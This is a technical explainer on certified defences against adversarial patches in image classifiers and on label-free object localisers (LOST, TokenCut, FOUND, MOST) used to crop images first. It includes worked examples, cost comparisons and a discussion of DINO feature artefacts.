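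Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.3% with a 3% patch to 43.7% with a 64 by 64 patch, which covers about 8% of the image. The example patch, at 6.8% of the crop, falls between these two sizes, but this comparison is probably too pessimistic. A 64-pixel mask on the object hides the same part of it whether or not the system has removed the background, and the most damaging pair of masks determines whether an image is certified. Cropping removes only the surroundings, which could have helped the classifier when most of the object was hidden.

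Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to the German road-sign collection, whose pictures already show the sign fairly close up, using 36 masks that each hid 8 to 9% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, the defence certified only 1.7% of images for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50. Masks at the border lowered the small network's accuracy by about 3%, but the four masks over the centre raised its error to between 50 and 59%, because they covered the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. With this network, the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

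Saxena and colleagues then trained the same networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing masks near the centre more often. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced defended accuracy on clean images by 0.6 and 2.4 points. They trained each network only once and tested 2,000 images. Most objects depend less on a central symbol than a speed-limit sign does, but anyone who applies double-masking to a crop should expect to retrain the classifier with masks of the right size relative to the crop.

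A builder can also give up part of the saving to use smaller masks. With 16 masks on the 123-pixel crop, the formula gives a mask width of 54 pixels, so each mask hides 19% of the crop. With 36 masks, each is 47 pixels wide and hides 15%, but the first round takes as much computation as it did on the full image, and the localiser adds more.

If the system enlarges the crop to 224 by 224, the 32-pixel patch grows to about 58 pixels, and the original set of 64-pixel masks no longer covers it at every position. The system must enlarge the masks and the stride along with the crop for the certificate to hold.

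Cropping could help most when the attacker has several patches. Against two patches, PatchCleanser treats every combination of two masks as one mask. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks in the first round alone, but with 9 masks there are only 36 pairs. To keep the computation manageable on full images, Xiang and colleagues had to use larger masks, spaced further apart, and certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images fell from 61.0% against one 2% patch to 43.8% against two 1% patches. Nobody seems to have run this test on crops.

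### Cheaper defences without a localiser

The comparison with 36 masks on the full image overstates the advantage of cropping, because PatchCleanser can also reduce computation by using fewer, larger masks. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of masks from 4 to 36 on ImageNet. The most accurate setting took 672.4 milliseconds per image and certified 60.5% of images, while the fastest took 78.8 milliseconds and certified 41.6%.

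In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the main certified patch defences on the same graphics card, an RTX A4000. The table shows some of their results for ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B, a common size of vision transformer) | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
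| PatchCleanser, efficient setting | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| Smoothed ViT, most robust setting | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| Smoothed ViT, efficient setting | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |

PatchCleanser's efficient setting is the fairest comparison for the crop. It needs 216 billion arithmetic operations per image, equal to about 12 passes of the undefended ViT-B at 17.6 billion each. This is close to the 10 passes of the cropped example, and the efficient setting certifies 55.1% of images without a localiser that an attacker could mislead.

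The crop may not save any computation. PatchCleanser's most robust setting averages 1,205 billion operations, or about 68 passes, although its default first round takes only 36. The difference probably comes from clean images whose masked copies get different predictions, which triggers a second round. If second rounds were equally common on the crop, the example would average about 18 passes. However, nine masks on the full image would have to be 96 pixels wide, and one of them could hide 61% of the object's box, while the crop's 64-pixel masks hide 27%. The crop might therefore certify more images with a similar amount of computation, but this would have to be tested.

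Smoothed ViT saves computation by dropping tokens. It gives the classifier narrow vertical strips of the image, typically 19 pixels wide, with everything else blank, and outputs the label that the most strips receive. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most 50 of the 224 possible strips, so it cannot change the output if the winning label leads by more than 100 votes. The transformer can drop the blank tiles, which a convolutional network would have to process, and this leaves at most 42 of the 196 tokens for each strip. The efficient setting takes about as much computation as 3.6 full passes in total, but clean accuracy drops sharply because the classifier gets only one strip at a time.

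PatchCURE applies double-masking to features inside the network instead of to pixels. It splits a transformer in two and, in the first part, lets tokens exchange information only within small groups. In the versions in the table, each group is a vertical strip 32 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch can affect at most two of the seven strips. It runs the first part once, then masks the resulting features and repeats only the second part. If the split comes after the twelfth and last layer, only a brief averaging and classification step is repeated, and the defence is almost as fast as the undefended network. An earlier split improves accuracy but reduces speed.

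Adding a localiser to PatchCURE's fastest version makes little sense. That version takes about one pass, so a one-pass localiser would halve its speed. Cropping would also enlarge the patch relative to the input, and Xiang and colleagues found this version the most sensitive of their designs to larger patches. However, it certifies 10.9 percentage points fewer images than PatchCleanser's efficient setting, so a cropped defence could compete if it certified more than about 50% of images in a few passes.

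These figures are from 2023, and newer work has reduced the computation further. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use only one round of masking in *CertMask*, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Cropping saves less computation in such a defence. If its mask set shrinks as PatchCleanser's does, from 36 masks to 9, the number of passes falls by a factor of four at most, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case falls from 666 passes to 46.

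*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended PatchCleanser to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no classification. One pass produces the outputs for all the labels, so the total computation stays close to that for a single label instead of being multiplied by the number of labels. For these images, a system that crops to one object would need a box for every object or one large box around all of them, and either would use up much of the computation saved by cropping.

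Defences without a certificate can need even less computation. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts of the image with unusual statistics and smooths them out before classification. The filter runs on a device's CPU while the GPU classifies, so it hardly affects the number of images processed per second. A localiser could also run in parallel, although it would still have to produce each image's box before that image could be classified. PatchBlock recovered up to 77% of a model's accuracy under strong patch attacks, but the researchers tested it with existing attacks and acknowledge that adaptive attackers may reduce its robustness.

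### Attacks that raise the cost

When the amount of computation a system does depends on the image, an attacker can try to make the system run slowly or do more computation instead of trying to change the label.

Published attacks of this kind target vision transformers that save computation by choosing which tokens to keep for each image. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes one, SlowFormer, which optimises a single patch to make these networks keep as many tokens as possible. The patch is universal, so the attacker computes it once and pastes it into any image.

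*A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) gives SlowFormer's results on three such networks. The patch raised A-ViT's computation from 3.70 to 4.60 billion operations per image, ATS's from 3.10 to 4.00 and AdaViT's from 2.25 to 3.20. It achieved 40.4% of the possible increase for AdaViT, 60.0% for ATS and 100% for A-ViT, which cancelled A-ViT's entire saving. Accuracy also fell by more than 76 points on all three networks, which could help a defender notice the attack.

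SlowFormer attacks token selection inside a classifier, and the survey's results do not include a separate localiser. But a localiser similarly determines how much of the image the most computationally intensive part of the system processes. If an attacker makes it return the whole image as the box, the defence has to use all 36 masks again. The first round then takes 37 passes, including the localiser's, which is one more than without a localiser. If the attacker also causes enough disagreement between the masked copies, the total can reach 667 passes.

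*Energy-Latency Attacks* notes that attacks of this type cannot push computation above the network's own maximum. Here that maximum is L + N passes, so a one-pass localiser adds less than 3% to the first round in the worst case. With 10 passes on a normal image and 37 on an attacked one, the average would stay below the 36 passes needed without the crop unless the attacker inflated the box in more than 96% of images.

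Average computation matters less, though, when a system has to respond within a fixed time. A camera system with just enough hardware for 10 passes per image would take 3.7 times as long for the first round on an inflated box, and would fall behind or skip images. To guarantee a response time, the defender needs enough hardware for the worst case, so cropping saves energy on normal images but doesn't reduce the hardware required.

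The defender could instead fix the number of masks at nine and let them grow with the box. This keeps the first round at 10 passes whatever the attacker does. But if the attacker inflates the box, the masks are 96 pixels wide, large enough to hide most of the object in the example, so the attacker would reduce the system's accuracy instead of its speed.

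## How an object is located without labels

Researchers looked for objects without labels long before vision transformers existed. Some wrote saliency rules, which mark an area as an object if, for example, its colours stand out from the rest of the picture. Others wrote region-proposal programs such as Selective Search and EdgeBoxes, which draw thousands of candidate boxes based on edges or on the similarity of neighbouring areas. A few of the boxes usually fit the object, but most don't, so researchers mainly used these programs to narrow the search for detectors trained with labels.

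Later methods compared candidate boxes across a collection of photographs and kept the regions that recurred. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of photographs, and a defence often has only one. The leading methods of this kind also took their features from VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet's labels.

*Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOST, which works on a single image, needs no candidate boxes and uses features learned without labels. The usual measure for such methods is CorLoc, the share of images whose predicted box overlaps a true box with an intersection over union above 0.5. Intersection over union is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. On the 5,011 photographs of the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, LOST reached a CorLoc of 61.9%, compared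 with 54.5% for the best of the earlier methods, 31.1% for EdgeBoxes and 18.8% for Selective Search.

### Why the tokens of one object resemble each other

LOST and most of its successors take their features from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. *MOST* (Rambhatla, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes the training procedure, which cuts two large views and several small ones out of each training picture. A student network processes all the views, while a teacher network processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the student until its output for every view matches the teacher's output for a large view. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

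A small view may show only a dog's ear, but the student's output must still match a view of most of the dog. This probably favours features that the ear shares with the rest of the animal. In their survey, Siméoni and colleagues report that in the trained network, tokens on the same object have similar features, and so do tokens on the background, but object tokens are not similar to background tokens. Joining every pair of similar tokens with a line therefore produces two separate clusters, one for the object and one for the background.

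Nobody has fully explained this property. When Siméoni and colleagues ran LOST on a transformer trained with ImageNet's labels instead of DINO, CorLoc fell from 61.9% to 16.9%. They could not tell whether DINO's training task or its stronger alterations of the training pictures made the difference. The type of network matters too, since a convolutional ResNet-50 trained with DINO reached only 36.8%.

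Locating objects without labels can still involve human choices. Siméoni, Sekkat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unsupervised Object Localization* that DINO learned from ImageNet, a curated collection, which arguably introduces some supervision.

The similarity is strongest between the tokens' key vectors in the last self-attention layer. LOST reached 61.9% with keys, 50.5% with values and 30.8% with queries. Comparing queries with keys, as self-attention does, also gave only about 31%. LOST therefore depends on comparing keys with each other, which the transformer never does in its own computation.

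The class token's attention is a more direct way to locate the object, but the result depends heavily on which attention head is used. A head is one of the parallel copies of self-attention within a layer. Siméoni and colleagues kept the 60% of tokens that received the most attention and drew a box around the largest connected area. The best of the six heads reached 45.8% and the worst 21.6%.

### LOST step by step

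LOST joins each token's keys from all the heads into one feature vector, f. For an image with N tokens, it then finds the box in five steps.

1. It builds a graph, in which a line connects each pair of tokens with similar features. For tokens p and q, the entry a_pq is 1 if f_p·f_q ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
2. It counts each token's connections, including the one to itself. This count is the token's degree, d_p = Σ_q a_pq. The token with the lowest degree becomes the seed, p*.
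3. It expands the seed. From the k tokens with the lowest degrees, a set written D_k, it keeps those similar to the seed: S = {q ∈ D_k : f_q·f_p* ≥ 0}.
4. It compares every token in the image with the whole set S. Token q belongs to the mask if Σ_{s∈S} f_q·f_s ≥ 0, which means that its similarity to the tokens in S is not negative on average.
5. It keeps the connected part of the mask that contains the seed, and draws the tightest box around it.

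When the seed was not expanded (k = 1), CorLoc was only 38.3%, because the box often enclosed just the most distinctive part of the object. CorLoc rose to 58.8% with k = 50 and 61.9% with k = 100, and changed little up to k = 200. Since k is a fixed number, it has to suit the tile size. With 8-pixel tiles, a 224 by 224 image has 784 tokens instead of 196, and 100 of them may not cover the object.

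Siméoni and colleagues assume that object tokens resemble each other more than they resemble background tokens, and vice versa. They also assume that the object covers less of the image than the background does. A background token then has many similar tokens and an object token has few, so they choose as the seed the token with the lowest degree, which should belong to the object.

The assumption about size fails on close-ups. If the object fills most of the picture, the seed can land in the background, and the box then encloses background that the defence is supposed to discard. LOST also assumes that the picture contains an object. Some token always has the lowest degree, so LOST returns a box even for a photograph of an empty field, without indicating to the classifier that no object is present.

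LOST puts two overlapping objects of the same kind in one box because it cannot separate them. For a defence this is a mild error that makes the box larger than necessary. An object partly hidden behind a pole is worse, because the mask may split in two and LOST keeps only the piece that contains the seed.

### TokenCut step by step

LOST begins its search from a single token. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), who are not the group behind APEX, instead use the whole graph in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery Using Normalized Cut*. Their method, TokenCut, divides all the tokens into two sets and then determines which set is the object.

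TokenCut starts from the same key vectors as LOST and measures the similarity of two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. The weight of the connection between tokens i and j is

E_ij = 1 if the cosine is at least τ, and ε otherwise

with τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.00001. The tiny weight ε keeps the whole graph connected. Without it, the object and the background could form two entirely separate graphs, and the calculation that follows would have no unique answer.

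A good division cuts few strong connections. Let C(A, B) be the total weight of the connections between sets A and B, and C(A, V) the total weight from A to all tokens, including those in A. The normalised cut is

Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B)/C(A, V) + C(A, B)/C(B, V)

and TokenCut looks for the division that makes it small. The denominators are there because minimising C(A, B) alone would often cut off a single token with few similar neighbours. For such a small set, C(A, V) is also small, so the fraction is large.

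Trying every division is impossible, since 196 tokens allow about 5 × 10⁵⁸ of them. TokenCut therefore uses a well-known approximation. It gives each token i a number y_i and collects the numbers in a vector y. If D is the matrix with the tokens' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, minimising the normalised cut is equivalent to minimising

yᵀ(D − E)y / yᵀDy, subject to yᵀD1 = 0

where 1 is a vector of ones and y may take only two different values, one for each set. The numerator equals the sum of E_ij(y_i − y_j)² over all pairs, so it grows when two similar tokens receive different numbers. The condition yᵀD1 = 0 rules out giving every token the same number.

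The approximation drops the restriction to two values and allows any real numbers. The problem then has an exact solution, which comes from the generalised eigenvector equation

(D − E)y = λDy

The smallest eigenvalue λ is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every token the same number, so it cannot separate them into groups. The solution is the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue, which gives similar numbers to tokens that belong together.

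TokenCut turns these numbers into a box as follows:

1. It splits the tokens at the mean of y. Tokens above the mean form one set and the rest form the other.
2. It finds the token whose number has the largest absolute value. The set that contains this token is the object's side.
3. It keeps the connected area around this token and draws the tightest box around it.

The rule for choosing the object's side assumes that a salient object has fewer connections to the rest of the graph. The condition yᵀD1 = 0 balances the two sides, so the side with less total connection weight must have numbers further from zero. The rule uses absolute values rather than signs because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still a solution.

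*TokenCut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the paper, tested other ways to split the numbers. Searching for the split with the lowest normalised cut gave a CorLoc of 67.3% on PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 68.8% for splitting at the mean, so the lowest cut does not always follow the object's outline. On about 20,000 photographs from MS-COCO, which are more crowded, the mean reached 58.8%, while k-means, a standard clustering method, reached 61.6%.

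TokenCut depends on features learned without labels even more than LOST does. Its CorLoc on PASCAL VOC 2007 dropped from 68.8% to 2.39% when it used a transformer trained on labels.

### Nine tokens worked by hand

As an example, a 48 by 48 pixel image is cut into nine tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, each represented by one token and numbered row by row. The object fills the top row (tokens 1, 2 and 3) and the background fills the other six tiles. All feature vectors have length 1. The similarity is 1 between two tokens from the same group and −0.5 between two tokens from different groups.

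In LOST's graph, each object token is connected to itself and the other two object tokens, so its degree is 3. Each background token has a degree of 6. The three object tokens tie for the lowest degree, so token 1 can serve as the seed. With k = 3, D_k consists of tokens 1, 2 and 3. All of them are similar to the seed, so S contains all three. An object token's similarities to S add up to 3 and a background token's add up to −1.5, so the mask is the top row. The row is a single connected region, and its bounding box is 48 pixels wide and 16 high, with a region fraction of one third.

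For TokenCut, each connection within a group has a weight of 1, and each of the 18 connections between the groups has a weight of 0.00001. Each object token has a degree of 3.00006, and each background token has a degree of 6.00003. The table gives the normalised cut for four of the 255 possible divisions.

| Set A (set B is the rest) | C(A, B) | C(A, V) | C(B, V) | Ncut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (the object) | 0.00018 | 9.00018 | 36.00018 | 0.000025 |
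| 1, 2 | 2.00012 | 6.00012 | 39.00024 | 0.385 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.00015 | 15.00021 | 30.00015 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.00006 | 3.00006 | 42.00030 | 0.714 |

The correct division has by far the lowest value. In the second and fourth rows, C(A, B) is practically the same whether one object token or two are cut off, but the denominators make the normalised cut almost twice as high for the single token.

The eigenvector gives the same result. All object tokens must have one value and all background tokens another, and the condition yᵀD1 = 0 requires the weighted totals of the two groups to cancel. The object tokens have a total weight of about 9 and the background tokens about 36, so the values are 4 for the object and −1 for the background, up to a common factor. The eigenvalue is 0.000025, the same as the normalised cut. The other seven non-zero eigenvalues are all 1, so this one is clearly the second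 smallest.

The mean of the nine numbers is (3 × 4 − 6 × 1)/9, or about 0.67. The object tokens are above it and the background tokens are below it. The largest absolute value, 4, belongs to the object, and the box is again the top row.

Now suppose that the object fills five tiles and the background four. In LOST's graph, object tokens have degree 5 and background tokens degree 4, so the seed falls in the background. TokenCut still separates the two groups perfectly, but the total weights are now about 25 for the object and 16 for the background, so the background tokens have the larger absolute values. TokenCut therefore also returns the background, which means that both methods pick the smaller group in this idealised case.

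Similarities in real images are less clear-cut, so LOST and TokenCut can disagree. Wang and colleagues show photographs in which TokenCut found a large object that LOST missed, though they chose these examples themselves. Deep Spectral Methods, a similar procedure from the same year, explicitly selects the smaller region as the object, and in some of the same photographs it confused a large object with the background.

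### Starting from the background

Siméoni and colleagues designed FOUND to avoid assumptions about the object's size. It looks for the background first and treats everything else as object.

The starting point is the token that receives the least attention from the class token in DINO's last layer. Since some heads separate the background more clearly than others, FOUND weights them. For head i, it counts the tokens whose attention is at or above the overall mean, and calls this count S_i. The head's weight is

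w_i = log(Σ_j S_j / S_i)

so a head that concentrates its attention on few tokens counts for more. If A_pi is the attention that token p receives in head i, the background seed is the token with the smallest Σ_i w_i A_pi. Every token whose cosine similarity to this seed is at least 0.3 counts as background, and the remaining tokens form a rough object mask.

Suppose that token 9 receives the least attention in the nine-token example. Tokens 4 to 9 are similar to it, so the object mask is the remaining top row. FOUND would still get the mask right with five object tiles and four background tiles, because it doesn't compare the sizes of the groups. It makes a different error when the background is varied. If the middle row were grass and the bottom row were sky, and their features were dissimilar, a seed in the sky would leave the grass in the object mask.

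FOUND corrects many such errors by training a single layer that converts a weighted sum of each token's DINO features into a probability that the token belongs to an object. The layer has 770 parameters and trains on 10,553 unlabelled photographs. For the first 100 training steps, its targets are the rough masks, after a filter has aligned their borders with edges in the picture. For the remaining 400, they are cleaned-up versions of the layer's own output. On ECSSD, a set of 1,000 photographs with outlined objects, the average intersection over union with the true outline rose from 63.7% for the rough masks to 80.7%.

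After training, the background seed and the attention weights are no longer needed. The system runs DINO, applies the layer and, when locating a single object, draws a box around the largest connected area. A defence that uses this system therefore locates the object with a fixed set of 770 numbers that an attacker can know in advance, whereas LOST and TokenCut build a new graph for every image.

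Training also improved LOST and TokenCut. Siméoni and colleagues trained an ordinary object detector on LOST's boxes, which raised CorLoc on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 61.9% to 65.7%. Wang and colleagues did the same with TokenCut's boxes, raising it from 68.8% to 71.4%. But both teams tested their detector on the photographs they had trained it on, so the gain on new photographs may be smaller. FOUND reached 72.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 after training on a different collection.

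The methods also differ greatly in speed. Siméoni and colleagues measured 80 images per second for FOUND, 64 for LOST and 0.4 for TokenCut on the same kind of graphics card, including the pass through DINO. TokenCut is slow because it computes the eigenvector. It takes 160 times as long as LOST, which would cancel the saving from double-masking on a crop.

Wang and colleagues reported a much shorter time, 0.32 seconds for a 480 by 480 image on another card. Such an image has 900 tokens, so its table of similarities is about 21 times as large as that of a 224 by 224 image. TokenCut may therefore be fast enough for small images, but a builder would need to measure its speed before relying on it.

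### Returning several objects

A photograph of a street has no single main object, but LOST and TokenCut each locate only one of the objects in it. Rambhatla and colleagues developed MOST to return a box for each object.

For each token, MOST examines a map of its similarity to every other token. The map usually has a compact bright area if the token is on an object, and tends to be more scattered if the token is on the background. MOST measures this disorder by entropy, which is low when a few values make up most of the map and high when many different values occur equally often.

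MOST averages each token's map over square windows 1 to 5 tokens wide and computes the entropy of each averaged map. An averaged map of n by n values passes if its entropy is below 1 + 0.5 log(n²). If a token's maps pass at more than half of the five window sizes, MOST counts the token as part of an object.

MOST then groups neighbouring tokens into pools using DBSCAN, a clustering method that does not need the number of groups to be set beforehand. Within each pool, it proceeds much like LOST. It takes the token with the lowest degree, removes dissimilar tokens, builds a mask from the rest and draws a box around the connected area. Finally, it discards boxes that are very small or cover the whole image.

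The entropy test makes no difference in the nine-token example. The map of an object token contains three values of 1 and six of −0.5, while that of a background token contains six of 1 and three of −0.5, so their entropy is the same and all nine tokens pass. The lowest-degree token in this single pool lies on the object, and the resulting box is the same as LOST's. The test matters more on real photographs. When Rambhatla and colleagues replaced it with LOST's rule of taking the 100 tokens with the lowest degrees, CorLoc on PASCAL VOC 2007 fell from 74.8% to 63.7%.

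The comparison between MOST's 74.8% and TokenCut's 68.8% favours MOST, because MOST returns several boxes and the researchers scored the one that best fitted a true object. They acknowledge that this is a best case. A defence can't choose a box this way because it doesn't know the true one. MOST also draws boxes around rocks, branches and water, which is useful for discovering unknown objects but gives a classifier more wrong regions to consider.

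On MS-COCO, MOST returned an average of 4.65 boxes per image. If a defence processed each box separately and each needed nine masks, as the 123-pixel box did, the first round of double-masking would take about 42 classifier passes, more than the 36 for the whole image. One large box around all the objects would avoid this but would include more of the background. MOST takes about 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.008 seconds for LOST in the same test.

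MaskCut, which Siméoni and colleagues describe in their survey, extends TokenCut to several objects in a simpler way. After finding one object, it sets all connections of that object's tokens to ε and solves the eigenvector problem again. It does this a fixed number of times, usually three, however many objects the picture contains.

### From tiles to pixels

All these methods find the object as a set of tiles, so the edges of the box follow tile edges. With 16-pixel tiles, even a localiser that marks every tile correctly returns a box of 128 or 144 pixels per side for the 123-pixel object, and the region fraction is 0.33 or 0.41 instead of 0.30. A square box of 128 pixels still needs nine masks for double-masking, but one of 144 pixels needs 16. If the localiser leaves out a tile that contains only a thin part of the object, such as the tip of a tail, the crop cuts that part off.

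Filters such as the bilateral solver can refine the mask by fitting it to colour edges in the picture. They usually improve it, but Siméoni and colleagues note that they can take a lot of computation and sometimes damage the mask. In one of their examples, the filter removed part of a dog's leg. A defence that crops to a rectangle needs these filters less than one that follows the object's outline.

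### Steps that block gradients

Gradient attacks such as PGD work only where a tiny change in the pixels also changes the result. The transformer's features and the similarities between them change smoothly with the pixels. But each method then makes yes-or-no decisions, which a tiny change usually doesn't affect. In the nine-token example, the similarity between the object and the background could rise from −0.5 to −0.1 without changing any connection in LOST's graph. Once it reached 0, all 18 connections between the groups would appear at the same time.

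| Method | Steps that change smoothly | Steps that are not differentiable |
|---|---|---|
| LOST | Features and their products | Threshold for each connection; choice of the seed and of the k lowest degrees; selection of S; threshold for the mask; connected area |
| TokenCut | Features and cosines; the eigenvector, if the connection weights vary smoothly | Threshold for each connection; split at the mean; choice of the object's side; connected area |
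| FOUND, after training | Features and each token's probability | Conversion of probabilities into a mask; choice of the largest connected area |
| MOST | Features, similarity maps and their averages | Entropy test and vote; grouping into pools; choice of the lowest-degree token; threshold for the mask; connected area |

In all four methods, the box itself also moves in steps of a whole tile.

These steps make a simple gradient attack on the box fail, but they do not make the box stable, because an attacker can still target the smooth quantities that feed into them. FOUND is the most exposed, since everything up to its token probabilities is differentiable. TokenCut is not much harder to turn into a smooth function. Wang and colleagues tested a version that weights every connection above the threshold by its actual similarity instead of 1. Its CorLoc on PASCAL VOC 2007 was 68.9%, practically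 the same as the original's, so an attacker could compute gradients through the eigenvector in this version and then test the resulting image on the original TokenCut.

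## Choosing the image features and checking the boxes

LOST, TokenCut, FOUND and MOST all take their features from a pre-trained network, and the choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. With DINO's features, TokenCut's CorLoc on PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) is about 7 points higher than LOST's, but TokenCut's own score varies by more than 50 points depending on the network.

Most comparisons use two more photo collections. PASCAL VOC 2012 (VOC12) has 11,540 images in the same 20 categories as VOC07, and COCO20K has 19,817 images chosen at random from MS-COCO. Siméoni and colleagues note in their survey that the VOC images generally show a single large object, while COCO20K includes images with several.

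### Three generations of DINO

DINO dates from 2021. Its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, add a training task in which the network predicts the features of hidden image tiles. Both do better than DINO when a trained layer processes their tokens, for example to outline every object in a street scene, so someone building the defence might expect DINOv3 to give the best boxes.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report this in *DINOv3*. They ran TokenCut on each network's output features (the token vectors after the last layer) and searched for the best similarity threshold. The table gives CorLoc in percent.

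| Network | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small | 61.1 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| DINO, base | 60.1 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| DINOv2, giant | 55.6 | 60.4 | 45.4 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 66.1 | 69.5 | 55.1 |

However, DINO does better with the key vectors of its last attention layer, which TokenCut normally uses. With those, Wang and colleagues reached 68.8%, 72.1% and 58.8% in 2022 using the small DINO network. A builder can choose the features, so it is fairer to compare DINO at its best setting, where it beats the largest DINOv3 on all three collections.

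The largest DINOv3 is also impractical as a localiser. It has 7 billion parameters, while the ViT-B classifier has about 86 million, so it needs roughly 80 times as much arithmetic for the same number of tokens. One pass therefore takes more than twice as much arithmetic as the 36 classifier passes in the first round of double-masking on the whole image.

Meta also released smaller versions of DINOv3. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested these by running TokenCut on their keys. The last three columns of the next table give the results after a correction explained below.

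| Network | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K | VOC07, corrected | VOC12, corrected | COCO20K, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small | 68.5 | 72.1 | 58.2 | – | – | – |
| DINO, base | 68.7 | 72.3 | 59.0 | – | – | – |
| DINOv2, small | 40.7 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 54.3 |
| DINOv2, base | 47.7 | 53.8 | 40.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2, large | 46.4 | 51.7 | 38.8 | 65.5 | 70.2 | 57.2 |
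| DINOv3, small | 39.6 | 46.0 | 29.0 | 65.4 | 70.6 | 54.2 |
| DINOv3, base | 42.5 | 47.5 | 27.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 39.9 | 45.7 | 27.2 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 54.5 |

Without the correction, every DINOv2 and DINOv3 network is more than 17 points behind DINO on all three collections. The tests differ in three ways from those in the DINOv3 report, which may explain why these results appear to contradict it.

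The gap between DINO and DINOv3 on VOC07 depends partly on the choice between keys and outputs. When Lin and colleagues switched from keys to outputs, the large DINOv3 rose from 39.9% to 48.6%. DINO scores lower with outputs, falling from 68.7% with keys to 60.1% for the base network in the DINOv3 report. Using outputs for both models narrows the gap from about 29 points to about 12, although the two output scores come from different papers.

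A gap of 17.5 points remains between the large DINOv3 and the 7-billion-parameter one. Either the network's size or the search for a threshold could explain this, and neither paper separates the two. If a network gives all its tokens fairly similar vectors, TokenCut's usual threshold of 0.2 connects almost all of them, and a higher one could help a great deal. DINOv2's scores hint that the search matters. In Lin and colleagues' tests on outputs, its VOC07 score fell as the network grew, from 51.7% to 42.1% to 36.8%, yet the even larger giant version reached 55.6% in the DINOv3 report.

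Both sets of results can therefore be right, and for a builder both favour the small DINO network with keys, which takes little compute and needs no special tuning. *DADO* (2025), which combines attention with depth to find objects, also chose the original DINO over DINOv2 after testing both, because the original preserved spatial detail better. DADO reached a CorLoc of 78.3% on VOC07 and 74.2% on VOC12.

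A builder could also take the features from the classifier itself, which would avoid the need for a second network. *Spec²R* (2026) repairs the token features of transformers trained with labels, and raised TokenCut's CorLoc on VOC07 by 29.85 points for FlexiViT and 14.45 for DeiT-III. None of the repaired networks scored higher than DINO.

### Patterns that appear on white noise

Lin and colleagues found a plausible reason for the newer networks' poor boxes by running those networks on white noise, in which every pixel is random and independent of the others. The tiles of such an image share no structure, so any spatial pattern in their features must come from the network.

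Lin and colleagues collected the key vectors of all the tiles, subtracted the mean, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the vectors vary most. For each direction, they mapped the tiles' values and measured whether neighbouring tiles had similar values. In the base version of DINOv3, the first 13 directions formed smooth waves across the image. DINOv2 had 62 such directions, some with patterns aligned to the grid. DINO showed only a weak gradient from top to bottom. They call the effect pareidolia, after the human tendency to see faces in clouds and stains.

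These few directions also account for most of the variation between tokens in real photographs. In DINOv3, 2% of the directions account for 65% of the variation, and in DINOv2, 8% account for 53%.

A small example shows why this ruins the boxes. Suppose each tile's token has only two numbers, the first from the noise pattern and the second from the image content. In the left half of the image, a tile on the object has the vector (3, 1) and a background tile beside it has (3, −1). In the right half, another tile on the object has (−3, 1). The cosine between the two left-hand tiles is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the cosine between the two object tiles is −0.8. TokenCut would connect the object to the background next to it and split the image down the middle.

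TokenCut made this kind of error on 34 to 58% of VOC07 images, depending on the network, missing the object and returning a box that ran along two borders of the image and covered at least 40% of it. In another test, it returned the same box for all 50 white-noise images with DINOv3's base network, whereas its boxes with DINO were scattered. Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper (2024), in *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation*, had already noticed that DINOv2's features encode where a tile lies in the image. Averaging over flipped copies reduced this bias but did not remove it.

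The correction shrinks the offending directions. If λⱼ is the variance along direction j on the noise image, and λ̃ is the median variance of the directions without a pattern, every token's value along direction j is multiplied by

αⱼ = √(λ̃ / λⱼ)

In the example, if the first number varies on noise 100 times as much as the median, α is 0.1 and the three vectors become (0.3, 1), (0.3, −1) and (−0.3, 1). The cosine between the two object tiles rises to 0.83, and the cosine between the object and its background neighbour falls to −0.83.

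The factors come from one noise image per network, without training or labels, and applying them adds only a small multiplication per token. CorLoc rose for all six networks on every collection, by up to 31.7 points. Shrinking the same number of random directions did not help, so the gain depends on which directions are shrunk.

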